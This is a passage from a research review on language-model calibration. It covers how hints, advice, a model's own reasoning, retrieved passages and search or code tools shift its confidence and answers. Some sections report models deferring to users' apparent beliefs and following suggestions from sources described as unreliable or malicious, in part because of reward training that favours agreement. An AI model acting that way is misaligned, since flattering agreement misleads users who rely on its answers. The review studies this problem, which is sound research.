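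| Stated accuracy | Correct shift | Gemma's shift | Qwen's shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | rules the answer out | +1.72 | +2.00 |
| 5% | −1.85 | +1.52 | +2.53 |
| 25% (chance) | 0 | +1.59 | +2.70 |
| 50% | +1.10 | +1.61 | +2.89 |
| 75% | +2.20 | +1.68 | +3.30 |
| 95% | +4.04 | +1.91 | +3.99 |

A predictor with 0% accuracy is always wrong, so a model should never choose its answer. Yet its suggestion raised the rate at which Qwen chose that answer from 49% to 79%, and Gemma's rate from 49% to 73%. As the stated accuracy goes from 5% to 95%, the correct shift in log-odds grows by 5.89, but Qwen's grew by only 1.46 and Gemma's by 0.40. Gemma gave too much weight to a source that is right half the time and too little to one that is right 95% of the time.

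Both models could move away from an option when the hint ruled it out directly. The hint "A professor thinks the answer is not (X)" produced average shifts of −3.1 in Qwen and −1.5 in Gemma. But the models seem not to infer from a source's low accuracy that its suggested answer is probably wrong.

Describing the source as "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" reduced the average shift much more than a low accuracy figure did, but the shift was still positive, at about 0.44 in both models. It varied widely and was negative on some questions. In some runs the model rejected the suggestion because of the stated intent, and in others it treated it as an instruction.

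Warnings reduced the influence of the hints but did not remove it. The researchers put the professor's and the dog's hints inside a mock excerpt from a question-and-answer website, then added a sentence saying that the excerpt was untrusted and that the model should not rely on its answer. The warning roughly halved the shifts, to between 1.0 and 2.1. A shift of 1.0 is enough to raise an option from 30% to about 54%. Nearly all the suggested answers in this test were wrong, so the remaining influence mostly lowered the models' accuracy.

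### How training could produce the shift

Guo and colleagues propose that reward training could be responsible. If developers give a model a reward R whenever it chooses the suggested answer, and a penalty of weight β for departing from its original behaviour, the model does best by adding R/β to the log-odds of the suggested answer, regardless of the question or the source. Developers can set up such a reward unintentionally, because human raters sometimes reward agreement over accuracy.

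That result compares the trained model with its original version, given the same hint. The experiments compare the trained model with itself, with and without a hint. To connect the two, the researchers split the observed shift into three parts:

shift = A + B − C.

A is how the original model responded to the hint. B is how much training changed its answers with the hint, and it is the only one of the three that equals R/β. C is how much training changed its answers without a hint.

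Researchers tested this with a tiny model and 800 artificial questions. Hints from one source carried no information, while hints from another were right about 47.5% of the time. The model first learned to respond correctly to both, which meant ignoring the uninformative source. The researchers then rewarded it equally for following either source.

After this training, the uninformative source had a substantial effect, though still a smaller one than the better source. The average shift was again roughly constant over the middle range. Some questions also became more susceptible than others, although the researchers had not built in such differences. Responses to the two sources correlated at about 0.8, but at only 0.32 after the researchers removed C, so much of the shared susceptibility in this setting came from changes in the model's answers to questions without hints.

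The experiment shows that reward training can produce the pattern, but not that it did so in Qwen, Gemma or SmolLM3, whose training checkpoints the researchers didn't have. They also picked the stage of training to analyse because its curves resembled those of the language models. And they rewarded hint-following directly, while ordinary training presumably rewards it only as a side effect.

### Advice after a first answer

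Guo and colleagues gave the hint with the question, whereas Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, gave advice after the model had answered. Gemma 3 12B first chose between two possible latitudes for a city. In a second prompt, the researchers told it what another language model had answered and how accurate that model was, from 50% (chance) to 100%. They had invented this adviser, so they could make it agree, disagree or give no answer. They also either left Gemma's first answer visible or replaced it with "xx".

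Gemma changed its answer more often when the opposing adviser's stated accuracy was higher, but it gave in too easily. With two options, a model should switch when the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence, so it should keep any answer it holds with more than 50% confidence if the adviser is 50% accurate. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma usually switched in that case unless its initial confidence was above 77%. The threshold was 92% for a 60% accurate adviser and 96% for a 70% accurate one.

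Opposing advice changed Gemma's answer less often when Gemma could see its first answer (39.2% of the time) than when that answer was hidden (85.0%). Simple copying doesn't explain this, because when the researchers replaced the visible answer with a wrong one in a separate test on odd and even numbers, Gemma corrected it in most cases.

The effect also disappeared when the prompt attributed the visible answer to a different model. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports the related finding that models were more confident in an answer presented as their own than in one presented as the user's, and were better calibrated on the user's.

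Kumaran and colleagues also tracked Gemma's confidence in its first answer, using token probabilities that they had rescaled to match its accuracy. They compared it with the confidence that Bayes' rule would give:

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 points | +21 points |
| Agrees | +5 points | +9 points |
| Disagrees | −30 points | +9 points |

A positive number means Gemma was too confident. With its answer hidden, it responded about correctly to agreement but far too strongly to disagreement. On average, disagreement moved its confidence 2.6 times as far as it should have. The +9 in the bottom right is small because two large errors partly cancel out. Gemma overrates an answer it can see, which raises its confidence, and overreacts to disagreement, which lowers it.

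GPT-4o's errors didn't cancel out in this way. When advice opposed its first answer, it switched 83.8% of the time even with that answer visible, and its confidence in the first answer ended up 25 points too low.

The prompt said that the adviser had trained on the same dataset, so the two models might share mistakes. If they do, their agreement is weaker evidence than the researchers' Bayes' rule calculation assumes, and Gemma responded to it somewhat too strongly.

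It isn't clear why stated accuracy mattered so much more here than in Guo and colleagues' tests. Gemma 3 12B is several times larger than their models. Kumaran and colleagues used the prompt to explain what the accuracy figure meant, and they never described an adviser as worse than chance, the condition in which the smaller models' errors were greatest. In both studies, a source no better than guessing still changed models' answers.

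### Changing an answer and changing confidence

Guo and colleagues measured how often a model chose the suggested option, and Kumaran and colleagues measured changes of answer and token probabilities. Neither study asked a model to state its confidence. A model can choose an answer without reporting high confidence in it. For example, it might adopt option C on a friend's advice and report 40% confidence, which could be accurate.

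Some systems treat agreement among repeated answers as confidence. If a dog suggested a typical option that Qwen had chosen in half its runs, Qwen would choose it in 92% of them and look much more certain by that measure. The confidence percentage that Qwen states might change by a different amount, as the two measures did in Zhang and colleagues' city-guessing game.

A model can also use an answer that it judges to be wrong when asked to check it. Kawada and Kellis asked models to check proposed solutions to logic problems, and separately gave them the same solutions as outside evidence while they solved the problems. The models adopted 93% to 100% of the solutions they had correctly rejected. A low confidence rating from a separate check therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will ignore a bad suggestion.

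These experiments can't measure an excess update either, because the stated accuracies were fictional. In Guo and colleagues' test of stated accuracy, the suggested answers were right on 40.5% of Gemma's questions and 44% of Qwen's, regardless of the accuracy stated in the prompt. A model that correctly used a stated accuracy of 95% would therefore become overconfident. A fair test would compare the model's confidence with the confidence that the description justified, not with the model's actual accuracy.

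### Evidence from larger and newer models

Guo and colleagues tested only small models because hundreds of runs per question would have cost too much on large ones. Nobody has repeated the dog experiment on a frontier model, but several studies have tested parts of the question.

The best current models can be much harder to sway in conversation. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, measured how far a model's expressed belief in a claim follows the user's apparent belief when the user offers no new evidence. Other models judged both beliefs from the text. A score of 100 means the model's log-odds move as far as the user's, and the ideal is 0. Claude Fable 5 scored 1, GPT-5.6 Sol 7, Gemini 3.7 Flash 16 and GLM-5.2 28. At GLM-5.2's score, a model that gives a claim a 50% chance when the user seems undecided would give it about 65% when the user seems 90% sure.

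Scores were higher when users assigned a task that took the claim for granted, such as writing a report based on it. Claude Fable 5 rose to 19 and Gemini 3.7 Flash to 65. Botas and colleagues counted only tasks where the truth of the claim clearly mattered, so harmless compliance does not explain these scores. A model that resists a claim in conversation may therefore still accept it while working on a task.

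Newer models also respond to how a prompt presents information. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) asked models to state probabilities before and after receiving a new piece of information, in 15 setups that included GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. In 13 of them, the probability moved less when the prompt began "Someone said that" than when it presented the same information as something learned. The difference was 2.0 to 8.9 points. These probabilities were about everyday situations, not the model's own success, and Jhang does not say how large the difference should be.

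Labels such as "expert" have a stronger effect. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) gave four models yes/no questions along with a group's unanimous answer. On reading-comprehension questions, the models followed a wrong answer 36.5% of the time when it was attributed to nine experts, compared with 16.0% when it was attributed to nine other language models. Friends had about as much influence as language models, which is consistent with the gap Guo and colleagues found between professor and friend.

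It is harder to say whether the experts got too much weight. For Llama 3.3 70B, nine mistaken experts shifted the log-odds by 7.97. Nine independent experts who were each right only 71% of the time would justify the same shift. Bajaj and Tiganj made the groups right half the time, but didn't tell the models this.

*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on reliability. The researchers asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, then gave them answers attributed to named news websites with varying reliability ratings. Models changed their answers by almost the same amount for good and bad sources, and the correlation between reliability and the size of the change was only 0.03. Larger and newer models, including GPT-5, the newest, were better at resisting false claims but no better at telling good sources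 from bad ones. GPT-5 kept 92% of its correct answers when it received a wrong one.

A low correlation is partly reasonable here, because a news site's general rating is weak evidence of whether it has the right teacher-to-pupil ratio for Angola in 1984, and the researchers assigned false claims to good and bad sites alike. But the models also made little use of their ability to judge sources. When Ashkinaze and colleagues asked them to rate each source before answering again, their ratings correlated with the real ones at 0.41, and the size of their updates then correlated with their own ratings at 0.46.

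## Reasoning steps, the model's own and borrowed

A model can also write out its reasoning before it answers. This text, called a chain of thought, is part of the model's context, like a user's hint, and it can change the model's confidence in two ways. It can bring up evidence about whether an answer is right, such as a date the model recalls or a rival answer. It can also make the final answer easier to predict from the text before it, whether or not that answer is right.

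The second effect matters most when researchers read confidence from token probabilities. If x is the question, r the reasoning and a the final answer, then

P(a | x) = Σᵣ P(r | x) · P(a | x, r).

The left side is how often the model gives answer a over many attempts. After a single chain of thought, a researcher sees only the last factor, P(a | x, r). Suppose a model's reasoning leads to C in six attempts out of ten and to B in the other four, and the model always follows its reasoning. The model will give its final letter a probability near 100% every time, although its answers are split 60 to 40 across attempts.

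How much a model's confidence should change after reasoning depends on what its earlier estimate was about. If the model answers a set of questions directly and then again with reasoning, its average confidence should rise by as much as its accuracy does. But if it estimates beforehand how well it will do with reasoning, its average confidence afterwards should be about the same, because the estimate already includes the expected effect of reasoning, though confidence should rise on some questions and fall on others.

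### Higher confidence in wrong answers

In *Multiple Choice Questions*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025) tested seven models, from Mistral-7B to GPT-4o, on MMLU, which has more than 15,000 questions in 57 subjects. They gave each model every question twice, asking once for only the letter of the answer and once for at least three steps of reasoning before the letter. They measured confidence by the probability the model assigned to the letter it chose.

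Reasoning raised the average confidence of all seven models, and more so on wrong answers than on right ones. Part of that difference is a ceiling effect, since the models were already more confident in their right answers and that confidence had less room to rise. The two prompts also produced different sets of wrong answers.

A cleaner test uses only the questions where a model chose the same letter both times, because its accuracy on those can't change. The calibration error still rose in all seven models, from 0.06 to 0.21 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.07 to 0.09 in GPT-4o. On the full set of questions, GPT-4o's calibration error fell slightly, from 0.13 to 0.11, because its gain in accuracy more than made up for the extra confidence.

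In one case, the model's reasoning did not support its answer. The model had to pick which of four options is not a symptom of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. Its reasoning described all four as symptoms, including bradycardia (a slow heartbeat), but it then chose bradycardia. The answer was correct, and the model was about 10 points more confident than when it had answered directly. Token probabilities still partly reflected whether the reasoning was correct. After a coherent but mistaken argument on another question, the chosen letter had a probability of 94%, compared with over 99% when the reasoning was correct.

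### Commitment to an answer already written

Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, looked for the cause of this effect in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They call the cause implicit answer conditioning, meaning that the reasoning reaches a conclusion before the model writes its answer, so the answer's probability measures how well the answer agrees with the reasoning. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the probability of the eventual answer rose at nearly the same rate during reasoning whether that answer was right or wrong.

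To test the explanation, they took about 3,900 chains of thought that contained the model's final answer and masked every mention of it. They then recomputed the probability the model gave to that answer. The answers themselves didn't change, so accuracy stayed fixed. Their main measure was the prediction rejection ratio, which shows how well discarding the least confident answers removes errors. It is 1 when confidence orders the answers perfectly and 0 when the order is random.

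Without reasoning, the ratio was 0.498. Reasoning lowered it to 0.141, and masking the answer raised it to 0.475. Masking the same number of random words raised it only to 0.210. On MathVista, a set of visual maths problems, the ratio was 0.522 without reasoning and 0.115 with it, and masking the answer helped much less, raising it only to 0.200. The answer to a maths problem may be predictable from the reasoning steps even when the number itself is missing.

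Welch and colleagues also had Qwen3-VL-8B reason through and answer each of 200 MathVista problems several times in one conversation, with all its earlier reasoning and answers still visible. The probability of its answer was clearly below 1 in the first round and close to 1 from the second round on. They state that the model did not become more accurate, though they plot only the probabilities. After the first round, the model could predict its answer by copying the previous one, so the near-certainty contains almost no information about the problem.

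A model is also less likely to change its answer when it can see that answer, as Kumaran and colleagues found with Gemma 3 12B. When advice agreed with the visible answer or no advice was given, Gemma never switched. Asking a model to "check again" in the same conversation may therefore produce little more than the same answer.

### Reasoning that brings up doubts

Reasoning can also lower confidence where it should be low. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, gave 270 open-ended questions to DeepSeek R1-32B, a reasoning model, and asked for an answer and a confidence percentage. They controlled the length of its reasoning by cutting it off or by adding the word "Wait" to make it continue.

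Without reasoning, the model's stated confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.56). With 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning, the AUROC rose to 0.80 and accuracy rose from 41% to 63%. Average confidence stayed near 95% on right answers and fell to about 80% on wrong ones. Overall confidence can only have changed by a few points while accuracy rose by 22, so the excess update was clearly negative.

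As with other kinds of help, the hard-easy effect alone could produce a negative excess update. The factual questions are more informative because reasoning hardly changed accuracy on them. With about 220 tokens of reasoning, accuracy rose only from 51% to 53%, but the model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones much better, with AUROC rising from 0.66 to 0.84.

The model was still overconfident. It answered 63% of questions correctly, with average confidence of 95% on its right answers and 80% on its wrong ones. Its overall average confidence was therefore about 89%, 26 points above its accuracy.

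Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models. Both groups wrote out steps and then stated their confidence. The reasoning models did better on every calibration measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. On TriviaQA, for instance, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had a calibration error of 0.129 and its reasoning counterpart, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, had 0.042, although their accuracy was almost equal. (The paper prints identical results for two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3, on all six datasets. This is probably a copying error, so six of the 36 comparisons are uncertain.)

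The researchers also stopped the reasoning after each tenth of its length and asked the model to rate its confidence. Reasoning models generally became better calibrated as they reasoned. Ordinary models did not consistently improve, and on one of the two datasets their Brier scores were best before they had written anything.

To find out which parts of the reasoning mattered, Yoon and colleagues removed them one at a time from R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's text and asked it again. The TriviaQA results were:

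| Reasoning the model saw | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| No discussion of its own confidence | 72.2% | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| No phrases such as "I think" or "maybe" | 72.6% | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| No alternatives or backtracking | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| None | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Removing alternatives and backtracking turned the reasoning text into a one-sided argument for the final answer. The model stayed just as accurate, but its calibration error was no better than with no reasoning. Removing the phrases of doubt made the model overconfident but improved its AUROC. It then gave nearly every answer a confidence of either 95% or 65%, and the answers rated 95% were usually right.

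The benefit therefore seems to come mainly from considering other answers, and explicit discussion of confidence added little. Podolak and Verma's experiment can't separate the two effects, because they instructed the model to keep reassessing its confidence as it reasoned.

### What another model can read in the reasoning

If a model's reasoning contains the evidence behind its confidence, another model should be able to recover that confidence from the reasoning. Podolak and Verma gave DeepSeek's reasoning to GPT-4o-mini, which listed the answers DeepSeek had considered and then predicted which one DeepSeek would choose. They used the spread of GPT-4o-mini's probabilities over these answers as an uncertainty score.

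When GPT-4o-mini saw about 3,400 tokens of reasoning, its score separated DeepSeek's right and wrong answers almost as well as DeepSeek's own stated confidence did (AUROC 0.841 against 0.851). When GPT-4o-mini saw little or no reasoning, the two scores were only weakly related.

However, the prompt gave the reader an advantage by telling GPT-4o-mini to add the correct answer to the list of options. If DeepSeek had considered only one answer, the list would contain two serious options when that answer was wrong and only one when it was right. This could make the reader look more uncertain about wrong answers even when the reasoning showed no sign of a problem.

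The two scores also had a correlation of only 0.57, so they often ranked questions differently despite their similar AUROCs. Combining them might work better than using either alone.

Podolak and Verma's experiment shows that the text contains a useful signal. They also conclude that DeepSeek has no hidden sense of its own uncertainty to draw on, but the experiment doesn't establish this. A model could have other information that it doesn't report, as Kale's probes showed for other models.

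### A second pass that looks for flaws

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, tested whether a model could improve its confidence estimates by reviewing its own reasoning. The model answered a question and stated its confidence. A fresh session of the same model then received the question, along with the reasoning and answer, which were attributed to "the first model". It gave a new confidence rating but could not change the answer.

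The review prompt had three versions. One only asked the reviewer to think about the reasoning. Another told it to identify the flaws. The most critical version did the same but left out the original confidence rating, so the reviewer could not anchor on it.

Averaged over models, the neutral prompt made calibration slightly worse, and the critical prompts usually improved it. The models that improved were o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, especially on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best calibrated of the models before the review, became more overconfident, and the share of its ratings between 90% and 95% nearly doubled.

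A chemistry question that all three models got wrong illustrates the difference. o3-mini gave its answer 95% confidence. It kept that rating after the neutral review but lowered it to 75% and 80% under the two critical prompts. Claude's confidence started at 90% and rose to 95% under all three prompts, and it reported no significant flaws.

A review that finds no flaw is strong evidence that an answer is right only if the reviewer would probably have noticed a flaw. Suppose a reviewer objects to 30% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. A clean review multiplies the odds that the answer is right by 0.9/0.7, which should raise 70% confidence only to 75%. An objection should lower the same 70% to 44%. A model that reviews its own work may miss most of its mistakes, because the misunderstanding that caused them can also affect the review. Kadavath and colleagues' model faced a similar problem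 when it received its own wrong solutions as hints.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement in o3-mini and DeepSeek came from spotting errors. Telling an overconfident model to look for flaws could lower all its confidence ratings, which would improve calibration on hard questions without helping a user find the wrong answers. Mei and colleagues don't report AUROC, which would distinguish the two explanations. On StrategyQA, where the models were more accurate, the most critical prompt slightly worsened average calibration, as would happen if it lowered confidence in every answer.

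### Do these findings conflict?

Fu and colleagues found that reasoning usually worsens calibration, while Podolak and Verma and Yoon and colleagues found that it improves stated confidence. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. Welch and colleagues compared several measures on the same MathVista problems, using Qwen3-VL-8B and a version of it trained to reason at length. The figures are prediction rejection ratios, so higher is better:

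| Measure of confidence | No reasoning | Prompted reasoning | Trained reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.432 | 0.219 | 0.011 |
| Probability of "yes" when asked if the answer is correct | 0.473 | 0.557 | 0.291 |
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.345 | 0.684 | 0.767 |

Accuracy on single answers rose from 63.6% without reasoning to 70.4% with prompted reasoning and 80.3% with trained reasoning, while token probabilities went from useful to almost worthless for finding errors. Agreement among samples became a better measure of confidence because each sample includes its own reasoning. Agreement therefore estimates P(a | x), the probability of an answer given the question, which can't be estimated from a single chain of thought. Its calibration error fell in all sixteen combinations of model and dataset that had a version without reasoning, but measuring it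 requires ten times as many attempts.

The model's own yes-or-no check gave mixed results, so avoiding token probabilities isn't enough to ensure good calibration. The kind of reasoning also matters. In Yoon and colleagues' tests, ordinary models wrote steps and stated percentages as the reasoning models did, but the steps didn't reliably improve their calibration. Ordinary models rarely backtrack, and one-sided reasoning can raise stated confidence as well.

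More reasoning of the same kind doesn't reliably improve calibration either. Mei and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from low to high. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8 points and calibration error fell by 5.5. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose only a little and calibration error rose much more. On questions the models got wrong at every effort level, calibration error rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude.

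Accuracy on those questions is zero, so the calibration error equals the average confidence, which rose even though accuracy did not. But the researchers picked the questions after seeing that every answer was wrong. If more effort makes a model more accurate overall, some extra confidence is reasonable, and part of it will fall on wrong answers. The SimpleQA result is better evidence that confidence rose too much, because it includes all the questions.

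Most of Podolak and Verma's gains on factual questions came from the first few hundred tokens, while Mei and colleagues started with models that were already reasoning. Yoon and colleagues likewise found that adding "Wait" to a finished chain of thought did not reliably improve calibration. It may be that the model considers the main alternatives early in its reasoning and then mostly repeats arguments for the answer it has chosen.

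*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) proposes that a model commits to an early guess and then accumulates text that supports it. The paper's evidence for this theory is weak. The theory predicts that calibration error eventually rises with more reasoning, but on 47 trick questions, Llama-3.1-8B's error fell from 0.104 with light reasoning to 0.015 with heavy reasoning. The paper also reports overconfidence above 25 points at every reasoning level, which is impossible where the calibration error is 0.015, or 1.5 points.

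### Reasoning written by another model

There is much less data on a model's confidence when the reasoning steps come from another model. Li and Goyal found that giving a model the opening of a stronger model's reasoning often does little to help it solve hard problems, but they didn't ask the models how confident they were. In Podolak and Verma's study, the reader model predicted what DeepSeek would answer rather than estimating its own chance of success.

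One form of borrowed reasoning does seem to improve calibration. Yoon and colleagues gave ordinary models three examples of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's reasoning on other questions, including its doubts and changes of direction. On TriviaQA, GLM-4-32B's calibration error fell from 0.150 to 0.029, while its accuracy rose by less than two points. Qwen2.5-32B's calibration error fell from 0.135 to 0.091 with no change in accuracy. The examples contained no information about the new questions, so the models had picked up a way of reasoning, at least while the examples remained in the prompt.

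Borrowed steps about the question itself could have the opposite effect. People and models often tidy a solution before they pass it on, leaving out rejected answers and false starts. In Yoon and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4.1 edited R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's reasoning in this way, and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was much worse calibrated on the edited version. A tidied argument from another model might therefore raise confidence more than the original would, even if both lead to the same success rate.

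The name attached to the steps could also matter. In Kumaran and colleagues' tests, Gemma stopped favoring a visible answer when the prompt attributed it to a different model, so a model may more readily doubt reasoning that it doesn't treat as its own. A test would give models the same reasoning with and without its false starts, and under different names, and measure both their confidence and their success.

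## Retrieved documents, search and code tools

A model can also get help from outside the conversation. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection of documents and adds the best matches to the prompt before the model answers. An agent, meaning a model that works in steps and can take actions, can instead call a search engine or run code. The agent has to decide whether it needs the tool, and that decision is another clue to how it rates its own ability.

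### One helpful passage or none

The articles that raised P(IK) in Kadavath and colleagues' test usually contained the answer, but a real search often misses it. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, tested both cases by mixing helpful passages with unhelpful ones that resembled the question in wording and meaning. A Llama model answered English questions and a Qwen model answered Chinese ones, both with roughly 7 billion parameters. The researchers measured confidence by the agreement among 16 sampled answers, and also asked the models to state it. The results are Brier scores, so lower is better:

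| Passages in the prompt | Agreement, English | Stated, English | Agreement, Chinese | Stated, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.127 | 0.445 | 0.250 | 0.477 |
| 10 unhelpful | 0.192 | 0.139 | 0.261 | 0.441 |
| 1 helpful, 9 unhelpful | 0.026 | 0.208 | 0.078 | 0.119 |
| 5 helpful, 5 unhelpful | 0.010 | 0.023 | 0.150 | 0.242 |
| 1 helpful, 19 unhelpful | 0.028 | 0.042 | 0.075 | 0.124 |

One helpful passage greatly improved the agreement scores, even among 19 unhelpful ones. When no passage helped, the scores became less reliable in English, while their reliability changed little in Chinese.

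Some of the improvement in Brier score comes from higher accuracy alone. A model that is 100% confident in every answer has a Brier score equal to its error rate, so it would score 0.026 if it were right 97.4% of the time, even though its confidence would not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Zhou and colleagues found that the models were mostly underconfident when they had a helpful passage, so they were not certain of every answer.

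The scores also leave out questions that the model declined to answer. This may be why the score for stated confidence in English seems to improve from 0.445 to 0.139 with ten unhelpful passages. If the model declines the questions it finds hardest, its score covers only the easier ones.

Without passages, Qwen2.5-7B declined 2.7% of questions and answered 40% correctly. With ten unhelpful passages, it declined 36.3%, including more than a third of the questions it should have been able to answer, and its success rate fell to about 11%. With one helpful passage among the ten, it declined none and answered 86.3% correctly. Unhelpful passages can therefore sharply lower a model's success rate, and a model that kept its earlier confidence after a failed search would be far too confident.

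Software can reduce the damage from unhelpful retrieved passages by comparing the model's uncertainty with and without them. Zhou and colleagues used this comparison to judge whether the model already knew the answer, and let it decline only if it apparently didn't. With ten unhelpful passages, the model declined 28.2% of answerable questions, compared with 77.0% under a simple confidence cutoff.

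### Contradictory and irrelevant passages

Some retrieved passages support a wrong answer. In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how such passages affect a model's stated confidence, as groundwork for a training method. When given three passages from a real search, each of their four small open models had a calibration error above 0.4, averaged over four sets of questions. They didn't run the same models without passages, so this result alone can't show that retrieval made calibration worse.

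In their more informative controlled test, each model received one passage that supported the right answer, either alone or with two others that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written. When the extra passages contradicted the supporting passage, calibration error rose by an average of 31.6% in Llama-3.1-8B and 35.1% in a small DeepSeek model. The models picked one of the competing answers with about the same confidence as they had without conflicting passages, so lower accuracy must explain most of the rise.

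Irrelevant passages, by contrast, raised average confidence and made it less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Some models in Zhang and colleagues' city-guessing game also grew more confident after exchanges that contained no clues.

Liu and colleagues argue that a model should fall back on its own knowledge when passages contradict each other. That seems too strict. If a model doesn't know the answer and two passages give different answers, one of them correct, picking one at random gives it a 50% chance of being right. Its confidence should be lower than if it had read a single good passage, but higher than before it read anything.

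Earlier work had found large differences between models in how documents affect their confidence. Ozaki, Kato and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Confidence in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, gave models medical multiple-choice questions and measured confidence as the probability of the chosen option. When Llama 2 70B answered correctly, its confidence rose from 0.42 to about 0.54 with a supporting document placed before the question, but was about 0.41 with three irrelevant ones. Phi-3.5's confidence in its wrong answers rose from 0.51 to at least 0.80, even when all three documents were irrelevant. For PMC-LLaMA, a model trained on medical text, confidence in right answers fell from 0.56 to 0.33 with a supporting document.

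The irrelevant documents in that study came from unrelated questions, so they should have been easy to recognise. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* provides a harder test with newer models. Agents used file-search and code tools to answer 41 questions about financial documents, three times each. They had either the relevant documents alone or a full folder that included many distracting ones.

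In the full folder, Claude Fable 5's success rate fell by about 9 points and its average confidence by 3.5, counting only answers for which it stated a confidence. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate fell by 4 points and its confidence by less than one. Confidence therefore fell about 5 points too little for Claude Fable 5 and about 3 points too little for GPT-5.6 Sol. The hard-easy effect predicts this pattern whenever a task gets harder, and with only 41 questions, gaps this small could be due to chance. The grading was also unreliable because it marked some correct answers wrong over details such as date format.

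### Search compared with code

A code interpreter differs from a search engine in that it often reports when something has gone wrong. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, compared the two tools in a pilot study with one small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, in three set-ups:

- **No tool:** the model answered from what it already knew.
- **Prompted tool use:** the prompt explained how to call the tool, but the model had no extra training.
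- **Trained tool use:** the model first learned to use the tool through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with rewards.

The search model answered factual questions from the Natural Questions and HotpotQA datasets. The code model could run Python while solving mathematics problems from MATH-500 and from the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American competition.

To compare confidence fairly, the researchers averaged it over the questions that the model got wrong in all three set-ups. This keeps the questions the same and the success rate at zero. Each cell below gives the results without the tool, with prompted use and with trained use, in that order:

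| Questions | Tool | Success rate (%) | Confidence on shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 15.5 → 34.3 → 43.1 | 0.879 → 0.901 → 0.948 |
| HotpotQA | Search | 18.7 → 22.4 → 27.4 | 0.859 → 0.911 → 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 12.2 → 4.4 → 18.2 | 0.968 → 0.915 → 0.868 |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 15.7 → 5.8 → 19.8 | 0.968 → 0.904 → 0.879 |
| MATH-500 | Code | 63.4 → 48.6 → 77.0 | 0.971 → 0.913 → 0.890 |

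Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers on both datasets, and code made it less confident on all three. The differences between no tool use and trained tool use were statistically significant. Xuan and colleagues conclude that search causes severe overconfidence and that code reduces it.

### Confidence on errors and overall overconfidence

A model's confidence on errors can rise without widening the gap between its confidence and its success rate. On Natural Questions, trained search raised the success rate by 27.6 points, which justified some extra confidence, even on questions the model still got wrong. Confidence on the shared errors rose by only 6.9 points.

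Xuan and colleagues report the overall calibration error of the trained models, but not of the model without tools. The missing figure can be estimated by assuming that the model's confidence on the shared errors was typical of all its answers. Its overconfidence on Natural Questions was then about 87.9 − 15.5 = 72 points. The same estimate for each dataset, next to the reported calibration error of the trained model, gives:

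| Questions | Without the tool (estimate) | With trained tool use |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 72 points | 53 points |
| HotpotQA | 67 points | 70 points |
| AIME 2024 | 85 points | 69 points |
| AIME 2025 | 81 points | 69 points |
| MATH-500 | 34 points | 15 points |

Search probably made the model less overconfident overall on Natural Questions, by about 20 points. The model was still extremely overconfident, and the hard-easy effect could account for the improvement. HotpotQA is better evidence for the researchers' view, because search made its questions easier but didn't reduce overconfidence. However, the estimated increase in overconfidence is only about 3 points.

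The result for trained code use is harder to attribute to a hard-easy effect, because confidence on errors fell by 8 to 10 points while success rose. Prompted code use lowered confidence on errors by 5 to 6 points but lowered success by 8 to 15 points, so it probably made the model more overconfident.

On AIME 2024, even the trained code model's confidence distinguished correct from incorrect answers no better than chance (AUROC 0.489). The trained search model reached an AUROC of 0.600 on Natural Questions.

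### Noisy evidence or missing feedback

Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to the feedback each tool gives. A faulty program often crashes or prints an error message, but a search nearly always returns something, whether or not it answers the question. The model may become more confident just because it has searched, and it may treat a page as support for its answer when the page only shares words with the question.

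Suppose 40% of the model's wrong solutions cause a visible error when it runs its code, and only 10% of its right ones do. An error then multiplies the odds that a solution is right by 0.1/0.4, which lowers a 30% chance of success to about 10%. A clean run multiplies them by 0.9/0.6 and raises the chance to about 39%. If a search returns pages equally often for answers that turn out right and wrong, only the content of those pages should change the model's confidence.

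Some evidence suggests that the act of searching alone affects a model's confidence. *SMARTCAL* (2024) found that a model tended to state 80% confidence whenever it had used search. Liu and colleagues' finding that irrelevant passages raised confidence is consistent with this.

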